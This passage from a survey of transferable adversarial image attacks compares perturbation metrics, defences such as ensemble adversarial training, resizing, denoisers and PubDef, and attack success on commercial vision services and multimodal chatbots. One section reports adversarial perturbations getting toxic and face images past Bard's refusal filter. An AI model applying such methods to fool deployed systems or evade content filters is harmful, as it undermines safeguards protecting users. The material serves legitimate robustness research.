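Two attacks can keep to the same budget and still change an image by very different amounts. If one moves every value by 16 and another moves only a quarter of them by 16, the second has half the root mean square change. Zhao and colleagues scored their attacks on five measures of visible difference. The root mean square changes in this table are approximate conversions from one of those measures. SSIM compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images. The Fréchet inception distance is lower for closer images.

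| Attack | Root mean square change (0 to 255 scale) | SSIM | Fréchet inception distance | Success on Inception v3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 0.71 | 34 | 43.6 |
| DI | 10.2 | 0.71 | 66 | 69.8 |
| Variance tuning | 11.0 | 0.69 | 52 | 67.1 |
| FIA | 12.0 | 0.65 | 140 | 88.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 14.6 | 0.58 | 48 | 55.8 |
| CDA (generator, ResNet-152 surrogate) | 15.7 | 0.61 | 1,099 | 97.8 |

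Dong and colleagues had wondered whether momentum helps partly by making perturbations larger. Here it made them larger by nearly half, at 14.6 out of a maximum of 16. But DI transferred better than MI-FGSM while changing the image hardly more than PGD did, so an attack can transfer much better without changing the image much more. Yu and colleagues also found little correlation between a perturbation's overall size and its success.

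Zhao and colleagues conclude that all existing transfer attacks give up some invisibility. DI gives up very little as measured by pixel changes or SSIM, but its Fréchet distance is twice PGD's. The Fréchet distance compares images by the features an Inception network computes from them, so an attack that disturbs such features will raise it whether or not a person sees more noise. This means it partly measures transfer itself. All five measures are calculated scores, and none is a substitute for asking people what they can see.

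Software can also identify an attack from its perturbations. The same team trained a small network on 400 perturbed images per attack, then tested whether it could tell which attack had made each of 100 others. It recognised CDA every time and MI-FGSM 98% of the time, but Admix only 4% of the time, mostly confusing it with similar attacks. CDA was even easier to recognise from the target model's labels, which were "harp" for almost every image.

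### Weights and saved files

Scores could also depend on which trained weights were used, a detail papers often leave out. A name such as "ResNet-50" covers more than one set. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer, more robust set but don't measure the effect of switching. Switching could raise or lower success rates, since a more robust target is harder to fool, while earlier experiments found that a slightly robust surrogate makes examples that transfer better. If a paper compares its new attack, run on one set of weights, with old scores from another, readers can't separate the effect of the attack from that of the weights.

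Success rates can also depend on whether the images are saved before testing, and in what format. Many researchers test adversarial examples straight from the optimiser, with fractional pixel values that an ordinary image file can't store. Wang and colleagues recommend saving them as PNG or JPG first. Saving as PNG should usually make little difference. With ten steps of 1.6, a pixel value that starts as a whole number can end up 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8 or 16 away from it, and rounding moves it by at most 0.4. JPG compression discards fine detail and can change pixel values by much more, so success rates measured on JPG files come from a harder test than those measured on PNG files.

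## Defended models and deployed services

Saving an adversarial example as a JPG file can weaken it. From 2017, some defenders tried to weaken such examples deliberately by altering or cleaning each image before classifying it. Others trained their models on adversarial examples made on other models. Most of these defences stopped the transfer attacks of their day but did worse against later ones. Commercial services are harder to attack because the attacker doesn't know their models, training data or even full list of labels.

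### Training on other models' examples

Kurakin and colleagues adversarially trained an Inception v3 on one-step examples computed on the network itself as it learned. The network resisted one-step attacks, and because iterative attacks transferred poorly, the researchers concluded that it would resist black-box attackers too. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that it was still vulnerable to them. A one-step attack computed on the defended network gave it an error rate of 26.6%, but the same attack computed on an undefended Inception v4 gave it 36.3%, so the attacker did better without access to the defended network.

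The network had learned to produce misleading gradients. Suppose its loss is 1.0 at the original image. To the left, the loss dips to 0.9 and then climbs to 4.0 at the edge of the perturbation budget. To the right, it rises to 1.1 and then falls to 0.5. The gradient at the image points right, so a one-step attack ends at a loss of 0.5. An undefended network without the dip has a gradient that points left, so an example made on it raises the defended network's loss to 4.0. Tramèr and colleagues confirmed this by taking a small random step before computing the gradient, which raised the white-box error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%.

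To remedy this, they took some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the new network can't influence. The last column of the table gives the error under the worst of 20 attacks transferred from networks that weren't used in training.

| Model (error rate, %) | Clean images | One-step white-box attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
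| Trained on its own examples | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Ensemble adversarial training (three-model version) | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Trained on its own examples | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The best ensemble-trained model lost only about seven points of accuracy to the strongest transferred attack. But that attack was FGSM, because iterative attacks then transferred badly. Within months, adding momentum made them transfer better. The ensemble-trained networks became the standard defended targets in later papers, and by 2019 Lin and colleagues' combined attack fooled three of them nearly every time.

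### Resizing at random

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) defended a network by randomly resizing and padding its input, without changing the network itself. The diverse inputs method later used the same transformations. The defence gives 12,528 possible versions of an image, and the attacker can't know which one the network will receive. The network still classified 97.3% to 99.3% of clean images correctly, from a set it had classified perfectly without the defence.

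In the main test, the attacker had the network's weights but didn't know about the resizing. These are the accuracies under attack:

| Attack | Inception v3 (%) | With resizing (%) | Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 (%) | With resizing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget of 10 | 33.0 | 52.4 | 90.2 | 94.3 |
| DeepFool | 0 | 98.3 | 0.2 | 99.1 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0 | 96.9 | 0.9 | 98.8 |

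Xie and colleagues concluded that resizing works against iterative attacks because these attacks overfit the exact network and resizing destroys their structure. That is probably only part of the reason. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack both search for the smallest perturbation that works, so almost any disturbance can undo it. FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget, and resizing was much less effective against it. The test therefore provides little evidence about iterative attacks that also use the whole budget, as most transfer attacks do.

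In the NIPS 2017 contest, resizing combined with the ensemble-trained network scored 92.4% and came second of 107 teams. The ensemble-trained network alone scored 77.3%, although it had led the first round with 95.3%. It became public after that round, so attackers could use it as a surrogate. Attacks using diverse inputs later weakened this defence considerably.

Other random defences also looked stronger in early tests than they were. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-tested BaRT, which applies several random transformations to each image. The original test used approximate gradients, and exact ones made the attack far stronger.

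### Cleaning the image

HGD, the high-level representation guided denoiser, won the contest's defence track. This network estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the image. It is trained to make the classifier's late-layer features for the denoised image match those for the unperturbed original, because leftover noise that is negligible in the pixels can grow as it passes through the layers.

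HGD averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the submitted attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues report that its accuracy fell as low as 11.8% against some of them. Another entry randomly perturbed each image before giving it to the published ensemble-trained network. Its accuracy never fell below 53.6%, even against attacks that used that network's weights. Attackers can choose which attack to use, so the second entry arguably did better, though the contest ranked defences by their average accuracy. Translation-invariant attacks later reduced HGD's accuracy further.

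The neural representation purifier (NRP) of 2020 also trains a cleaning network. It learns without labels from images perturbed to distort the features of a separate network, so one purifier can protect many classifiers. In 2021, Wang and He tested nine defences, including NRP, HGD and random resizing, and their strongest combination of attacks defeated most of that protection.

Diffusion-based purification doesn't need examples of attacks. It adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to recover images from noise. Stronger attacks have made this defense less effective too, but it still offers some protection. In the 2026 benchmark, DeCoWA fooled DiffPure less than half as often as it fooled an undefended VGG-16.

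### A defence for this threat alone

Adversarial training is meant to resist an attacker who knows everything about the model, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) instead designed a defence only against attackers who use public models, don't train their own and can't make many queries. They argued that this is the attacker to plan for, because a company can keep its weights secret and watch for suspicious queries but can't stop someone from downloading a public model and using it as a surrogate.

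The defender trains one model on clean images and on examples made in advance from public surrogates:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[J(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, J(f_\theta(x_i^{adv}), y)\right]$$

Each $i$ is one pairing of a surrogate with an attack, and $\pi_i$ is its weight. The examples don't depend on the parameters $\theta$, so the defender computes them once. Sitawarin and colleagues first considered training four models, one against each of four surrogates, and choosing among them at random. With both sides playing their best strategies, this would give 73.0% accuracy. A single model trained against all four surrogates reached 90.4% to 96.3%, depending on the surrogate.

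The PubDef evaluation used 264 attacks, made by running 11 algorithms on 24 public models. The "attacked" columns show accuracy under whichever of these lowered it most. TRS is a defence based on the theory that smooth models with dissimilar gradients resist transfer.

| Defence (accuracy, %) | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked | ImageNet clean | ImageNet attacked |
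|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 32.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9 | 66.7 | 63.9 | 39.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

PubDef beat adversarial training on both measures and cost less than two points of accuracy on clean ImageNet images. (The paper's introduction puts its lead over any earlier defence on CIFAR-100 at 18 points, but TRS cuts that to about 12.)

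The defense by Sitawarin and colleagues was trained only on PGD examples from three or four surrogates, yet attacks it hadn't seen lowered its accuracy by just 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 on ImageNet. They took this as a sign that the many transfer attacks are more alike than researchers had assumed. Variety in how the surrogates were trained mattered more than their number. Leaving out the one trained to withstand image corruptions lowered accuracy by 31.7 points, while using all 24 public models instead of four raised it by about one point.

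PubDef protects only against attacks that fit its assumptions. A white-box attack reduces its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, a query attack with 1,000 queries reduces it to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for an adversarially trained model. Adding random noise as a defence against queries raises PubDef's accuracy to 79.8%. An attacker who trains a private surrogate might also get past PubDef, but the study didn't test this.

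### Commercial vision services

Liu and colleagues' test on Clarifai covered one service and a few hundred images. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested four services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They used two tasks, recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and classifying gender. For each task, they combined surrogates, training methods and nine attacks into 180 settings and made examples from 200 images per setting, or 36,000 examples per task.

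It was hard to define a successful attack on a deployed service, because a service returns several labels from its own vocabulary. One service's first three labels for a picture of a baseball were "sports", "sphere" and "baseball". Mao and colleagues listed by hand the labels that matched each class, and ignored labels below a confidence threshold. They counted an image as misclassified if no correct label remained, and as matched if the surrogate's wrong label appeared.

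The first two columns below give averages over the attacks made on ResNet surrogates. The last column comes from a separate experiment that used no gradients. Mao and colleagues shifted every pixel value up or down at random by about 25 levels, drawing new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they reached 1,000 tries.

| Service | Misclassified (%) | Matched (%) | Misclassified, random patterns (%) |
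|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 | 39.1 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 | 36.7 |
| Amazon | 7.1 | 3.8 | 16.5 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 9.7 | 25.4 |

So an attacker who picked a method at random would usually fail. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these figures, because they used few classes and different confidence thresholds.

Several findings contradict what researchers believed from laboratory tests:

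- Earlier work had found that simpler surrogates are better. On the services, VGG-16 beat the shallower VGG-11 and VGG-13 and also the deeper VGG-19, by about eight points. ResNets of different depths did equally well on objects, although ResNet-34 was the best of three against a VGG-16 on the researchers' own machine.
- Earlier work had found that VGG surrogates transfer best. No family of surrogates dominated here.
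- Pretraining a surrogate on all of ImageNet made it more accurate, which should make it more like the target. It raised the matching rate by about two points but lowered the misclassification rate by about the same amount.
- A larger gap between the surrogate's top two logits didn't reliably improve transfer. A larger gap between the two probabilities did.

They also say that their matching rates contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that targeted examples almost never transfer. This claim is less convincing because a match requires only the surrogate's own wrong label, which is often the easiest one to reach and can appear alongside the correct label, whereas Liu and colleagues chose target classes far in meaning from the true one.

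The laboratory finding that one-step attacks beat iterative ones did carry over, with FGSM about seven points ahead of PGD on objects. Mao and colleagues inferred that the gradient at the original image transfers best. But they also found a correlation above 0.8 between misclassification and the overall size of the perturbation, and FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed. The success of the random patterns suggests that size alone explains a good deal.

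None of the nine attacks used momentum or transformed images, so the study can't show whether the improvements made since 2017 work against commercial services. Attacks on chatbots provide better evidence on this question.

### Bard and its rivals

In 2023, companies began to release chatbots that accept images as well as text. These multimodal models usually pass the image through a vision encoder, a network that turns it into features the language model takes as input. An attacker may therefore be able to ignore the language model and attack public encoders.

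Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, perturbed 100 images from the NIPS 2017 contest with a budget of 16. They used SSA and CWA together on three public encoders, then asked each chatbot to describe the altered images. They counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, so a wrong colour or an invented background detail didn't count.

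| Chatbot | Wrong, clean images (%) | Wrong, adversarial images (%) | Adversarial images refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 0 | 22 | 5 |
| Bing Chat | 2 | 26 | 30 |
| GPT-4V | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| ERNIE Bot | 4 | 86 | 0 |

The tests on Bard ran in mid-September 2023 and those on GPT-4V on 13 October. Bing Chat refused many images because it detected the noise, and it gave wrong answers for 37% of the rest. GPT-4V gave vague descriptions instead of refusing. The 22% attack success rate against Bard comes from 100 images, so its margin of error is about eight points either way.

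An alternative attack used images designed to make whole public chatbots produce a chosen sentence, but it succeeded on Bard only 10% of the time. Dong and colleagues suggested that this was because vision encoders resemble each other more than language models do. Combining encoders also seemed to help. In a trial with 20 images, at most one fooled Bard when the attack used a single encoder, and four did when it used all three.

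Bard also refused pictures of faces and violent or pornographic images. With a budget of 16, perturbations got 4% to 8% of face pictures and 36% of a set of toxic images past the filter. Researchers have also found that adversarial text prompts made on one language model can work on others.

### Closed models in 2025 and 2026

Later attacks on chatbots are mostly targeted. The attacker picks a second image and tries to make the chatbot describe the first as if it were the second. M-Attack comes from a 2025 NeurIPS paper whose title claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, re-tested it on newer models, along with two of its successors and their own attack, IAU-FOA. (An MLLM is a multimodal large language model.)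 All four attacks used five public surrogates, 300 steps and a budget of 16 on 1,000 pairs of images. The last three rows date from August 2026.

| Closed model (success rate, %) | M-Attack | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9 | 52.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
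| Claude Opus 5 | Not tested | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not tested | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

These rates are much higher than most targeted attacks achieve on unseen ImageNet classifiers, partly because the standard for success was lower. GPT-4o compared the chatbot's descriptions of the perturbed image and the target image, and an attack succeeded if their similarity was at least 0.5 out of 1, which roughly means that they shared a subject. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results for a threshold of 0.9, at which its own attack, the best it tested, succeeded only 3.3% to 15.0% of the time on closed models.

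A threshold of 0.9 may be too strict, since two fair descriptions of one picture can differ. The lower threshold is still meaningful. An older attack, COA, averaged only 0.1% in Jia and colleagues' test, so the judge rarely scores a failed attack as a match. However, the high rates for IAU-FOA come from its inventors, and no independent group has replicated them.

It isn't clear that newer models resist these attacks better. All three attacks tested on both older and newer models did worse on GPT-5.6 Sol than on GPT-5.5, and worse on Claude Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8, but better on the newer Gemini than on the older one. *On Success and Simplicity: A Second Look at Transferable Vision-Language Attack Pipeline* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models against attacks that perturbed both image and text. But *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution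 Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% success on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

Attacks on chatbots still overfit to the surrogate. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes the weak transfer of earlier attacks to their reliance on the surrogate's final layer, an explanation that work on feature attacks against ImageNet classifiers had offered since 2018. Older remedies, such as transforming the images, also help. In a smaller test by Jia and colleagues, with 100 pairs and six closed models, IAU-FOA succeeded 67.5% of the time without transformations, 81.8% with Admix and 85.5% with their own changes of brightness and colour. Admix dates from 2021 and was designed for ImageNet classifiers, so at least some laboratory gains carry over to deployed models.

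Dong and colleagues had recommended cleaning images before a chatbot processes them, because adversarial training reduces accuracy too much and takes too much computation for models of this size. Jia and colleagues tried six such defences on the same 100 pairs. JPG compression lowered IAU-FOA's average success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%. DISCO, a learned purifier, was the most effective, lowering that rate to 58.7% and MPCAttack's from 69.0% to 38.2%. The 100 pairs seem to have been easier than average, since IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on the same six models over the full 1,000. The drops are therefore more informative than the success rates themselves.
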